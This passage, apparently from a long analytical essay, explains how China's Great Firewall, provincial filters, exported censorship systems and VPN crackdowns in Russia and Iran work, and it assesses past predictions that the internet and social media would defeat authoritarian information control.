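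When the name matches, the filter sends each of the two computers a forged message telling it to end the connection. Both do so because each message appears to come from the other. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, distinguished three types of Chinese equipment that do this, one of which sends the forged message three times. For the next 180 seconds, the filter also cuts off any new attempt by the same computer to reach the same server. The student sees an error page and may well think the newspaper is at fault.

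Cables and routers keep working normally during national filtering. Routers look for another path when a link fails, and since no link has failed, the network has no damage to route around.

Computer scientists have repeatedly found that 3% to 25% of the traffic the filter should stop gets through even when no one is trying to evade it, according to *The Locknet* (Batke and Edelson, 2025), a study by an editor at the magazine ChinaFile and a computer scientist at Northeastern University. Some gets through at busy times of day, when there is too much traffic to inspect. The equipment also seems to come from several manufacturers, each with its own flaws. In April 2024 the filter could reassemble a site's name that a browser had split between two packets, but dividing the same message another way still defeated it.

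The engineers of China's Great Firewall keep working to close gaps in it. A newer protocol called QUIC encrypts even the browser's first message, although with keys that anyone watching the connection can work out. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* found that since April 2024 the firewall has been decrypting these messages on a large scale to read the names of the sites being visited. Decryption takes so much computing power that even moderate traffic makes this part of the firewall less effective.

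### Companies, licences and real names

Messages sent within China, such as from Guangzhou to Shanghai, do not pass through the national filter. The government delegates the censorship of this traffic to companies. Any company that hosts users' posts in China, foreign companies included, must close, blacklist and report accounts that spread rumours or "illegal or negative information". Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Democracy Digest's *How China shut down the Internet*, says the authorities also leave people unsure of what they may say, so users censor themselves.

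Real-name registration makes those threats credible. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required phone companies, internet providers and social platforms to check their users' real identities, and since December 2019 anyone buying a new SIM card has had to submit to a face scan. The police can therefore identify a writer even when readers see only a pseudonym.

Most users also have little need for foreign services, because Chinese companies offer their own search engines, video sites and messaging apps. The government also limits access to foreign apps by controlling app stores. The monitoring group GreatFire, cited by Batke and Edelson, found that 66 of the 108 most downloaded apps worldwide were missing from Apple's Chinese app store. Since 2023, every app has needed a ministry's approval before a Chinese app store can carry it.

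In January 2025, more than half a million Americans, angry about a planned ban on TikTok, joined the Chinese app RedNote in two days and began swapping cat photos and homework with its Chinese users. China's internet regulator reportedly told RedNote to keep the Americans' posts out of Chinese users' feeds, and the company began recruiting moderators who could read English. Some of the newcomers soon reported sharp drops in views, and others complained that the app was showing them only other foreigners' posts. Because RedNote had an office and a licence in China, the regulator could act through the company without blocking traffic at the border.

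### A second wall in Henan

Henan, a Chinese province of nearly 100 million people, had its own internet filter in addition to the national one. Until recently, researchers believed that China ran its filter from the centre, with the same rules everywhere. In August 2023, users in Henan began to complain that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in China. Wu and colleagues rented servers in Henan and six other provinces and cities and tried 10,000 popular sites from each. The national filter blocked about 479 of them. Henan's filter blocked an average of 122, even when the traffic was going only to another Chinese province.

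In a longer test of 227 million web addresses, Henan's filter blocked 4.2 million at one time or another, while the national filter blocked 741,542. Henan's filter was usually less strict than a comparison of these totals would imply, because its operators kept adding and removing very broad rules, such as one against every address ending in .com.au. In the study's daily test of a million popular sites, three-quarters of the addresses that Henan blocked were blocked for fewer than 51 days in all.

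The Henan filter was also badly made. It recognised a banned name only in packets with the shortest possible header. On an American university's network, about a fifth of encrypted packets had such a header, so Wu and colleagues infer that the filter may catch about 20% of its targets. Computers in Henan may have different settings, so the true share could be quite different. Business sites made up an unusually large part of the blocklist, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the province wanted to limit financial news after a local banking scandal led to mass protests in 2022.

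It is less clear how many other provinces have done the same. A network engineer in Hebei told Radio Free Asia (2025) that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang had been running similar systems for at least four years. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* lists separate systems in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, but Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes the same work as "testing projects". Wu and colleagues looked for a provincial filter in Jiangsu and found none. They could test from only one cloud company's servers there, so they may have missed it, but Jiangsu seems more likely to have had a trial than a province-wide filter.

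### The filter as an export

The evidence about Jiangsu and Fujian comes from more than 500 gigabytes of files leaked in September 2025. Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, calls this the largest leak in the Great Firewall's history. The files belonged to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and to Geedge Networks, the company behind the exports to Myanmar and elsewhere. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018, according to *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026). Besides Myanmar, the company's known foreign customers are Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Ethiopia.

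Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million working web addresses from the files and tried them from inside four countries. They found 218,339 blocked in China, 113,796 in Pakistan, 3,131 in Myanmar and 299 in Algeria. Nearly 94% of the blocked addresses were missing from the two lists that researchers normally use to measure censorship, so earlier studies probably missed much of it. The test does not prove that Geedge's equipment did the blocking. In Pakistan, for example, the equipment runs alongside parts of older monitoring systems, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review.

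In Myanmar, Geedge's equipment reportedly monitors up to 81 million connections at once. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a government that buys the system can receive new features as software updates after Geedge has tested them in China. The buyer also gives up some secrecy, because Geedge's employees manage the systems remotely from China, and Global Voices reports that students at the laboratory get access to data about internet users in the customers' countries.

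Barlow's confidence rested partly on governments' technical ignorance, but a government that can buy a filter with maintenance included no longer needs to understand how it works.

### Growth behind the filter

China's experience is the clearest test of the weakest premise in the dictator's dilemma, that a government cannot have the technology in a controlled form. The premise is false, because China put most of its people online and grew much richer while filtering the internet. About 1.1 billion people in China were online by the end of 2024. That year they bought roughly 13 trillion yuan ($1.8 trillion) of goods online, compared with about $1.2 trillion in the United States.

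Batke and Edelson think that the forecasters misunderstood the Communist Party. Its leaders consider censorship as necessary to their rule as economic growth, and they want censorship most when the economy slows and people become discontented. They will therefore not relax their controls to gain a little growth, and will look for methods that harm the economy as little as possible.

China's economy might have grown faster without internet filtering, but the filter also protected Chinese companies from Google and Facebook, and nobody can observe how the economy would have done without it. Government offices probably spent more than $6.6 billion a year on internet censorship, according to a 2021 estimate by the researcher Ryan Fedasiuk. That is only about $7 per internet user, but the estimate leaves out much of the central government's spending and everything that companies pay their own censors.

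Filtering also hinders researchers and firms. Wu and colleagues found that Google, Gmail and docker.com, where programmers get widely used software tools, were blocked from inside China. The block on Google also covers its search engine for academic papers. On three days in early 2024, a company in Henan could not have opened the website of any Australian supplier whose address ended in .com.au. Businesses that need foreign services can use state-approved VPNs, but the authorities can see which sites they visit. The national filter can also block traffic by mistake. On 20 August 2025 it blocked all traffic on the port that secure websites use, causing what GFW Report, a group that monitors the filter, called "massive disruption".

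### What still gets through

The Geedge files also contain rare data on how much foreign traffic gets through. Geedge monitored the internet in Xinjiang, and Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, studied its weekly reports from January to July 2023 on two of the three main carriers. Traffic to and from other countries averaged just over 4% of all traffic crossing the region's border. The five most popular Chinese services had 25 times as many users as the five most popular foreign ones on Geedge's list, and carried 1,000 times as much data.

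About 48,000 internet addresses in Xinjiang connected to Google on an average day, but each exchanged only 1.7 megabytes, too little to load many web pages. Most of these attempts probably failed. Batke and Edelson estimate from the number of addresses that at least 0.4% of the region's population used a VPN each day, and they put the true share in the low single digits. Earlier estimates for China as a whole ranged from 3% to 30% of internet users.

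Batke and Edelson's lower figure is easier to defend than their upper one. The 4% is a share of traffic, and the share of people could be larger, since a person can read a banned newspaper every week while using nearly all their data on Chinese videos. Xinjiang is also the most heavily policed region in China, where having WhatsApp on a phone can lead to detention, so use may be higher elsewhere. Batke and Edelson reply that even double or triple the Xinjiang rate would probably still be below 10%, but that holds only if the Xinjiang rate is about 3% or less. Based on the files, a mass audience for blocked sites looks unlikely, but they don't rule out the 10% needed to support a claim of reach.

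For a few weeks around the start of June 2023, WhatsApp suddenly became much easier to reach on one carrier in Xinjiang, and the number of users there rose by several orders of magnitude. Batke and Edelson do not know why, but a new tool may have worked for a while, or a technical change may have let the traffic through. At its peak, WhatsApp accounted for only about 0.1% of all traffic. But the jump happened in the region where people had most to fear, which suggests that some of the apparent lack of interest in foreign services comes from the difficulty of using them.

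### The early sceptics

Several writers noticed the gap in the routing argument early. In 2003, when about 6% of Chinese people were online, Kalathil and Boas argued that the internet did not inherently threaten authoritarian rule, because governments could shape the network as they built it, decide who got access and use it for their own purposes.

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued more broadly in 2006 that a state does not need to control data everywhere, as long as it can put pressure on the people and companies within its borders who carry the data or profit from it. *Censorship and Global Cyberculture*, a textbook chapter, contrasts their many examples of successful censorship with Gilmore's line, which it treats as internet folklore.

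These writers deserve more credit than most sceptics who turn out to be right, because they also identified the methods China would use. The Chinese system still relies mainly on licensed companies, controlled access and pressure on intermediaries, and it now has many times as many users as when they wrote.

### The scores

The marks are for China, which has the most extensive filter of the countries Barlow named.

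| Prediction | Kind of claim | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Net routes around censorship (Gilmore, 1993, as applied to governments) | Control | False | False |
| Guard posts on the internet's frontiers will not work (Barlow, 1996) | Control | False | False |
| Authoritarian governments can go online and keep control (Kalathil and Boas, 2003) | Control, from sceptics | True | Due in 2028 |
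| States can control the internet through people and firms on their soil (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) | Control, from sceptics | True | Due in 2031 |

Gilmore's and Barlow's predictions count as failed whichever estimate of VPN use is right. Even the highest, 30% of internet users, falls far short of most adults. Gilmore named no country, so his prediction also applies to Iran, where it had failed by 2018 as well. Fewer than half of Iranians were online in 2014, so the internet could not have brought most adults blocked information for five years in a row by then.

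## VPNs and other circumvention tools

A national filter works only if its operators can tell where a request is going. A circumvention tool is software that hides a user's traffic or destination so that the traffic passes the filter. The most common kind is a virtual private network, or VPN.

When a student in Guangzhou uses a VPN to read a banned newspaper, the software encrypts every request, including the name of the newspaper's site, and sends it to a server abroad, for example in Tokyo. That server fetches the page and returns it over the same encrypted connection. The filter's operators can tell that a computer in Guangzhou is exchanging encrypted data with one in Tokyo, but not that the data comes from a newspaper.

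### How censors find a VPN

Censors cannot read the traffic inside a VPN, so they try to detect the VPN itself. The simplest way is to subscribe to one, note the addresses of its servers and block them, although the company can then rent new servers. Censors also look for patterns in the traffic. Many VPNs begin each connection with a recognisable message, and few people send all their traffic to one foreign address for hours during ordinary browsing. Some tools make even the first message look like random data, but this is also suspicious because an ordinary encrypted web connection begins with a partly readable message.

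Censors who identify VPNs by traffic patterns alone make many mistakes. Suppose that 1% of a million connections are VPNs, and that a detector classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,900 of the 10,000 VPN connections but also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 others, so half of the connections it blocks are not VPNs. A censor can reduce these errors by connecting to each suspected server with the VPN's protocol and blocking the server only if it responds as a VPN would. Some developers now build servers that behave like ordinary websites unless the client has a secret key.

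Even if a government could detect every VPN, blocking them all would harm people it has no wish to hurt. Companies use VPNs to link their offices and let staff work from home. When Chen and Yang (2019) studied Chinese students' use of a circumvention tool for *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the government was cutting off some cheaper VPNs during events such as the annual session of parliament but leaving them alone for most of the year. Chen and Yang presume that it held back because so many businesses relied on VPNs. A co-founder of the monitoring group GreatFire made a similar point to Index on Censorship (2017), saying the government would hear about it if companies could not reach what they needed.

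### Two forecasts from November 2013

On 20 November 2013 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, gave a lecture at the same Washington school where Clinton had joked about Jell-O. According to ETCentric's *Schmidt* (2013), he said, "We can end government censorship in a decade," and recommended that people "encrypt everything". The Reuters report carried by NDTV has him more cautiously seeing "a real chance" of eliminating both censorship and the possibility of censorship. Only the bolder wording can be judged right or wrong. Selyukh (2013), in *Google's Schmidt predicts end of censorship within a decade*, also treated it as a bold prediction.

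Schmidt's deadline passed in November 2023. Encryption had spread about as far as he could have hoped, and well over 90% of the pages people opened in Google Chrome were encrypted. But governments found other ways to censor. When Wikipedia's pages were unencrypted, China's filter could block individual articles on sensitive subjects. Encryption forced the government to choose between blocking everything and blocking nothing, and it has blocked the whole Chinese-language edition since 2015, according to Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*.

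GreatFire's co-founder, who uses the pseudonym Charlie Smith, thought Schmidt's timetable was too slow. In an article reproduced by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, Smith argued that Google could end online censorship in China "not in 10 years, but in just 10 days".

ChinaFile's *Charlie Smith* describes GreatFire's strategy, "collateral freedom", as copying blocked websites onto cloud services that the Chinese authorities consider too valuable to block. The model was GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. China had blocked it, but businesses needed it, and after an outcry the authorities restored access within days, according to GreatFire. GreatFire later used the method to unblock the Chinese Reuters site, and wanted Google to apply it on a much larger scale, starting by encrypting its Chinese search engine by default.

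Google began encrypting Chinese searches in early 2014. The Christian Science Monitor's *A great workaround for China's 'Great Firewall'?* reported that by mid-June China had blocked Google's search and Gmail almost completely. The block came around the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, so the encryption may not have been the reason. Google never carried out the rest of the plan, and three years after the forecast Smith wrote on GreatFire's site that activists were still waiting for the company to act.

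The plan's weakness was that anyone who lost Google could use Baidu, a Chinese search engine, while Chinese programmers had no good substitute for GitHub.

### Free access for students in Beijing

Schmidt and Smith both assumed that people would read uncensored information once they could get it. To test that assumption, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015, most of them at one of the most elite and liberal in the country. They set aside the 331 who already used circumvention tools and randomly chose 963 of the other 1,476 to get a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month. The remaining 513 got no access. The tool recorded which foreign sites each student visited, identifying students by number instead of name.

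Among students who received only access, 55% activated the tool. The low rate was not simply due to students missing the message, since 86% of those who won a subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated it within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated the tool hardly used it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly visited foreign news sites. Multiplying these shares (0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05) suggests that free access turned at most about 2% of the students into regular readers of foreign news.

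Active users spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, over half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, where encryption kept the logs from recording what they read or watched. Some of it was probably political. However, if the students were looking for political content, one would expect them to spend more time on foreign sites when sensitive news broke, and they did not.

Fear of the government was probably not the main obstacle either. Students knew the tool logged their browsing, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it at least once to view pornography, which China also censors.

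Of the students with access, 650 were also encouraged, over four months, to read foreign news. For the first two months they received newsletters describing blocked news sites, but these made little difference. They were then given four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer they could find on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. Among those who had activated the tool, reading time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week.

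The encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped in March 2016. Over the following year, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than students with access alone, counting those who never activated the tool as zero. The difference is small, but the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week. When the free subscriptions ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew them.

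The students' opinions had also changed by April 2017, more than a year after the last quiz. They rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale than students without the exposure did. They expected the Chinese economy to grow by 5.9% that year, nearly a percentage point less than the others expected. Among the others, 21% planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among students with the exposure. They were no more likely to say that they had joined protests. But they became less accurate about American growth, which they overestimated by more than before.

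The students passed on some of what they learned. The roommate of a student who read foreign news sites and knew about a sensitive event was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang used such results to simulate giving every student free access. The share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of offshore financial records, would rise by only three percentage points. If every student also received the encouragement, 98% could answer it.

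I̶t would be a mistake to apply these figures to China as a whole.

The participants were unusually privileged and well informed, and 24% of them had dropped out by the final survey. The simulation also leaves out the government's response, which would probably be a crackdown if a campaign reached that scale. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence that lack of access and lack of demand are separate obstacles. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

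### When people suddenly want a VPN

Demand for circumvention tools can also rise without encouragement from researchers. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, a photo-sharing app with millions of Chinese users. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. An average of 6,368 users a day posted in their sample before the block, and 3,376 a day, or 53% as many, posted after it. Those who posted after the block could do so only by getting round the filter.

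Many of them had only just learned to get around the filter. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. The tools also gave users access to everything else the filter blocked. New Twitter accounts in China increased more than sixfold that day, and blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia articles, including those on the Tiananmen killings, received a surge of views. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". The newcomers had not gone looking for politics, and almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users.

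The block still reduced Instagram's audience by almost half. The number of people who crossed the filter is uncertain because only a few per cent of users tag their location. Hobbs and Roberts estimate 8 to 16 million, based on assumptions about how many users Instagram had in China and how often they posted. Some of the change lasted. Among Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo when he died in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week of the block as in an average week before it. Total sign-ups had risen even more that week, so the typical newcomer was less political than other users.

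The government seems to have learned from this too. From November 2014 VPN companies reported growing disruption, and in January 2015 the authorities reportedly upgraded the firewall. They had moved more gradually against Google, slowing it for years before blocking it, which gave users time to move to other services. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and the risk of punishment is low.

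The COVID-19 outbreak raised demand for circumvention tools in China without any new block. After Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020, the number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from mainland China rose by up to 40% and later settled about 10% above its old level. Chang and colleagues estimate that Twitter gained roughly 320,000 users in China. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, Twitter use doubled and was still at that level a month later.

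People also read about subjects other than the virus. Views of Chinese Wikipedia articles on past leaders, such as Mao Zedong, rose by 42% relative to the rest of the site. On the same measure, views of such articles rose by about 20% in German and Italian and fell in Persian and Russian. Readers in Taiwan and elsewhere also use the Chinese edition, so the Wikipedia figures are weaker evidence about China than the Twitter ones. Twitter accounts run by activists and independent political writers gained far more followers from mainland China than expected from their earlier growth, and nearly 90% of the new followers were still following them a year later.

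These are large percentage increases from a very small base. China had about 900 million internet users in early 2020, so 320,000 people were less than 0.04% of them. A crisis can greatly increase the audience for censored information and still leave it far below a tenth of the population.

### China, Iran and Russia compared

Estimates of VPN use often count different people over different periods, and those for China range from 3% to 30% of internet users. The result depends heavily on who is asked. Among the students recruited in 2015, 22% at the elite university already used a circumvention tool, compared with 3.4% at the other university. The newest hard data, the leaked Xinjiang reports from 2023, point to the low end, at least for that region.

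In a nationwide poll by the independent Levada Centre in spring 2025, a little over a third of adults in Russia said they used a VPN at least occasionally. Some people may have hidden their use from the interviewer, and others may have started since.

Iran's figures are the highest and the least reliable. Between 2023 and 2025, Iranian officials and the Tehran E-Commerce Association, a trade body, commonly estimated that around 80% or more of internet users used circumvention tools. The association was campaigning against filtering, so it had a reason to prefer a high number. Maleki's 2023 survey recruited respondents mostly through circumvention tools, so it cannot show how common the tools are among all internet users.

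The gap between China and the other two is too large for these flaws to explain. The Instagram study suggests a reason. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, when most of its people were not yet online, and Chinese companies supplied alternatives. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, and Iran blocked Instagram and WhatsApp that September. By then, tens of millions of people had built friendships and businesses on these platforms, so they had a strong reason to get a VPN.

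### Russia raises the price

Russia has since made VPNs more troublesome to use. A law that took effect in September 2025 introduced fines for deliberately searching for material on the government's "extremist" list, including through a VPN. It also punished advertising for circumvention tools, though using a VPN remained legal in itself.

In March 2026 the authorities reportedly ordered providers to bar VPN users, and domestic services have been checking their visitors for VPN traffic. A website can compare a visitor's address with lists of known VPN servers, and an app can often check whether the phone is running a VPN. Users must then turn the VPN off to pay a bill and back on to read a foreign newspaper. This creates friction in Roberts's sense without requiring the filter to detect anything. According to *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026),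 a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews, some Russians now use several phones as well as VPNs, and the restrictions are pushing people towards MAX, a government-backed messaging app.

The state is also trying to limit collateral damage by keeping a list of permitted VPN addresses, so that it can block everyone else without cutting off approved users. In August, BFM.ru's *В России ужесточат проверку разрешенных VPN-сервисов* reported that officials wanted to remove from the list any address on which they found circumvention equipment. Such a list undermines collateral freedom because it lets a government block a student's VPN without also blocking a bank's.

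After Russia's parliamentary elections in September 2026, ten VPN services reported tighter restrictions within a week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). Another proposal would bar hosting companies from renting servers for a year to VPN owners named on an official register, and would require the companies to ask customers why they need a server (The Moscow Times' *В России начнут наказывать владельцев серверов за размещение VPN* (2026)).

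Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) reports that Russia's budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering. It also describes plans to make mobile data much more expensive for VPN users and to put companies' internal networks under the supervision of the FSB, the security service. By late October the digital ministry was discussing whether to send all traffic from foreign sites through the state's filtering equipment and limit its volume, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry considers limiting foreign internet traffic for Russian users* (2026). A cap on foreign traffic would affect VPN users no matter how well their tools disguised the connection, but it would also affect every business that depends on foreign services.

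The spending and the new rules suggest that earlier blocking left many VPNs working. They do not show that the government has lost control, any more than Soviet spending on jammers did.

### Did Iran lose control before 2026?

Iran comes closest to being a country where most adults could get around state blocking. If 80% of internet users had circumvention tools and about 80% of adults were online, 64% of adults could reach blocked services. If only 60% of users had the tools, that share would be 48%. The official and trade figures therefore would not have to be far wrong for the share to fall below half.

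The period also falls short of the required five years. Iran blocked Instagram and WhatsApp in September 2022, and an ordinary VPN was usually enough to get around the blocking until the blackout of January 2026 and the paid tiers of access that followed. The period therefore lasted a little over three years, and WhatsApp was legal again for the last of them. Telegram, which the government blocked in 2018, kept a very large audience, but there is no good evidence that most adults used it in every year.

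How people used their VPNs also matters. A shopkeeper who used one to sell carpets on Instagram was reaching a blocked service, but not necessarily any news the government wanted to hide. The Beijing students show how little foreign news people may read even with a good connection. But Instagram carried videos of protests and police violence in the same feed as the carpets, so many Iranians would have seen these without looking for them.

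Iran therefore did not meet the threshold before 2026. The fairest rating is "partly true", because the state probably lost control of information for about three years. That rating depends on counting everything on a blocked platform as blocked information.

### The scores

Schmidt's prediction is scored at its deadline in November 2023. GreatFire's is scored for China alone. The last row is for a hypothetical forecaster whose only prediction, made in 2015, was that at least a tenth of adults would use circumvention tools every week. That prediction is scored in 2025.

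| Prediction | Kind of claim | China | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption can end government censorship in a decade (Schmidt, 2013) | Control | False | Partly true | False |
| Google could end China's web censorship in ten days (GreatFire, 2013) | Control, if Google acted | Impossible to judge | Not covered | Not covered |
| Circumvention tools will reach a tenth of adults weekly (hypothetical, 2015) | Reach | Impossible to judge | True | True |

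Schmidt's mark for Iran is generous because it is based on only about fourteen months of mass VPN use before his deadline. Taken literally, his prediction failed in all three countries, because none of their governments stopped censoring. Russia's mark for reach is based on the assumption that at least three in ten of the people who told Levada they used a VPN did so every week.

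## Social media and protest

Social media can show people how many others in their city are angry about what the government has done, which a student reading a banned newspaper through a VPN would not learn. It can also help those people agree on when and where to meet. Social media therefore threatens the last of the five points of control, people's ability to act on news together.

### Why it matters to see the crowd

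Protesting is dangerous for the first few people and safer in a crowd, so many people will join only once enough others have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins.

Uprisings often surprise people, partly because a small change in one person's willingness to protest can decide whether others join. Suppose ten neighbours all dislike the government. One will march alone, one will join if one other person is marching, one needs two others, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. The first goes out, the second follows, and soon all ten are marching. But if the neighbour who needed one companion needs two instead, the first marches alone and nobody follows. The two groups are almost equally angry and would be hard to tell apart in an opinion poll.

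Whether the neighbours march depends as much on what they can see as on how they feel. Suppose the original ten live on different streets, and state television does not report the protest. The second neighbour doesn't know that the first is marching and stays at home, and so do the other eight. If the first neighbour posts a photograph that the others can see, all ten end up marching, though nobody has become angrier. The police can counter this by making protest more frightening. If arrests raise every threshold by one, the first neighbour also stays at home and nobody marches.

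Shirky (2011), in *The Political Power of Social Media*, borrowed the military term "shared awareness" for the closely related idea that each person understands the situation and knows that everyone else does too. Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, gave the example of the May 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, China. Corruption in the building trade was already an open secret. When badly built schools collapsed and killed children, parents shared evidence of the damage and of their own protests online, and the corruption became public knowledge. The government at first allowed reporting on the protests, but in June it began arresting the protesters.

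### Iran in 2009

In June 2009 huge crowds in Tehran protested against a presidential election they believed was rigged. Andrew Sullivan, a blogger at The Atlantic, responded with a post called "The Revolution Will Be Twittered". "You cannot stop people any longer. You cannot control them any longer," he wrote, in a passage that RealClearWorld's *Tweeting While Tehran Burns* (2009) later mocked. He argued that people could now bypass the established media, broadcast to one another and organise as never before. He was less sure that the government would fall. A longer extract in *Revolution a la Twitter* (2009) shows that he thought the revolt might be crushed, but that even then "the genie has escaped this Islamist bottle".

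The Sacramento Bee called the events in Iran a turning point in human history. In an editorial quoted in The Week's *Iran: The Twitter revolution*, the newspaper said it was now "nearly impossible for a repressive regime to control people's access to information", and doubted that any autocracy could survive for long without that control.

Mark Pfeifle, a former national security adviser to George W. Bush, wanted Twitter considered for a Nobel prize. In *A Nobel Peace Prize for Twitter?* (2009), he wrote about a video of a dying woman that had come to represent the struggle in Iran. He argued that Twitter had taken over the work of journalists who had to leave the country, and that without it Iranians would not have felt confident enough to stand up for freedom. According to the extract in Waging Nonviolence's *Is Twitter Nobel Peace Prize worthy?* (2009), he thought their confidence came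 from knowing the world was watching. This differs from the threshold argument, in which protesters need to see each other. Foreign attention makes protesters safer only if their government cares about foreign opinion.

Shirky was just as excited at the time. He told an interviewer, "This is it. The big one," and compared Tehran with Leipzig in 1989. Morozov replied in the magazine Dissent that commentators accepted the story readily because they thought they had seen it before, when young people with fax machines and photocopiers took on the dictators of eastern Europe.

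Other doubts came within days. The Monkey Cage's *What If We Twittered the Revolution and Nobody Came?* (2009) agreed that communication affects whether people expect others to protest, but argued that leaflets, posters and banging pots often work best. The columnist Thomas Friedman suspected that "bang-bang beats tweet-tweet". He was right about 2009, as the government put down the protests by force and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad served out his second term.

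### Ghonim's forecast and retraction

Wael Ghonim, who made the most famous forecast of the period, had organised a successful protest. In June 2010 Ghonim, a Google marketing manager, saw a photograph of Khaled Said, a young Egyptian whom police had killed, and anonymously set up a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said". It had more than 100,000 followers within three days. On 14 January 2011, the day Tunisia's president fled, Ghonim used the page to call a protest in Egypt for 25 January. In his TED talk *Let's design social media that drives real change*, he recalled telling the page's 300,000 users that if 100,000 people marched in Cairo, "no one is going to stop us".

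Ghonim had in effect announced a threshold for turnout, and Facebook let everyone watch the number of sign-ups approach it. The invitation reached over a million people, and more than 100,000 said they would come. Clicking a button is easy, so the count was a poor measure of how many people would face the police. But people could see from it that they were not alone, and enough of them came to start an uprising.

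President Hosni Mubarak gave up power on 11 February. Minutes later Ghonim said, "If you want to liberate a society, just give them the Internet," according to The Nation's *Revolution 2.0*. His reason was that the internet helps people fight a "media war" that the government had previously dominated.

Ghonim withdrew the claim about five years later. "I was wrong," he said in the TED talk, explaining that the tool that had united Egyptians against Mubarak later divided them. After the revolution, rumours and hate speech spread online, and people who supported neither the army nor the Islamists felt pressed to choose a side. In MIT Technology Review's *Remaking Social Media for the Next Revolution*, he added that Mubarak had largely ignored the internet, while the military-led government that followed used it to drown out critics with propaganda and to terrorise people who spoke out, tactics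 that Roberts calls flooding and fear.

### Gladwell, Morozov and the later Shirky

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued in The New Yorker in October 2010 that social media create the wrong kind of relationship for dangerous protest. He gave the example of four Black students who began a sit-in at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. They were two pairs of college roommates, and three of them had been to high school together. In his view, these strong ties gave them the courage to risk violence, while Facebook mostly provides weak ties, which are good for spreading ideas but require little of anybody. More than a million people had joined a Facebook page for the Save Darfur Coalition, and few had done anything else to help. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Tweeting Toward Freedom?* (2011), Gladwell's larger claim was that successful movements need discipline,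 strategy and hierarchy, which social media are bad at providing.

Evgeny Morozov objected in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that governments could use the same tools, perhaps more effectively than their opponents. Police could break into email accounts and study activists' contacts on Facebook, and officials could spread propaganda there. He also thought American support was making matters worse. During the 2009 protests, a State Department official had asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that Iranians could keep tweeting. Morozov believed such collaboration encouraged governments to treat American platforms as instruments of American policy and to build their own platforms.

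By 2011 Shirky was making a more modest claim than in 2009. His article listed successes, including the protests that forced out President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines in 2001, when people sent nearly seven million text messages in a week. It also listed failures in Belarus, Iran and Thailand. He expected social media to matter mainly by strengthening civil society, over "years and decades rather than weeks or months", with the slowest progress under the most authoritarian governments. He called Gladwell's criticism "correct but not central", since committed people could use the tools well even if most users were not committed. Gladwell replied by asking whether a lack of better ways to communicate had really been a problem for earlier revolutions.

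Shirky also described internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman's "cute cat theory", which holds that a government angers people who had no interest in politics when it blocks the site where everybody shares cat pictures. The theory resembles GreatFire's collateral freedom, except that the deterrent is public anger instead of economic damage.

### What VKontakte did to Russian protest

Social media users are younger and better educated than other people and might protest more even without it, so comparing cities would not answer Gladwell's question. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) avoided this problem in *Social Media and Protest Participation* by using an accident in the history of VKontakte (VK), Russia's largest social network.

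Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 after studying at St Petersburg State University. Fellow students were among the first to join, and they brought in friends from home. Some cities therefore got an early start on VK only because a few of their young people had studied there at the same time as Durov. The researchers compared these cities with others that had sent students several years earlier or later, because those cities also sent people to a leading university but lacked the chance connection to VK.

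In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. A 10% increase in a city's users of VK, a Russian social network, raised the probability of a protest there by about 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 19%.

VK apparently did not increase protest by turning people against the government. Before the protests, cities with more VK users showed more support for the government and had fewer people who said they were ready to demonstrate. Protests were less common where users were divided between VK and Facebook, as one would expect from the threshold argument, because people on different networks cannot see each other's plans.

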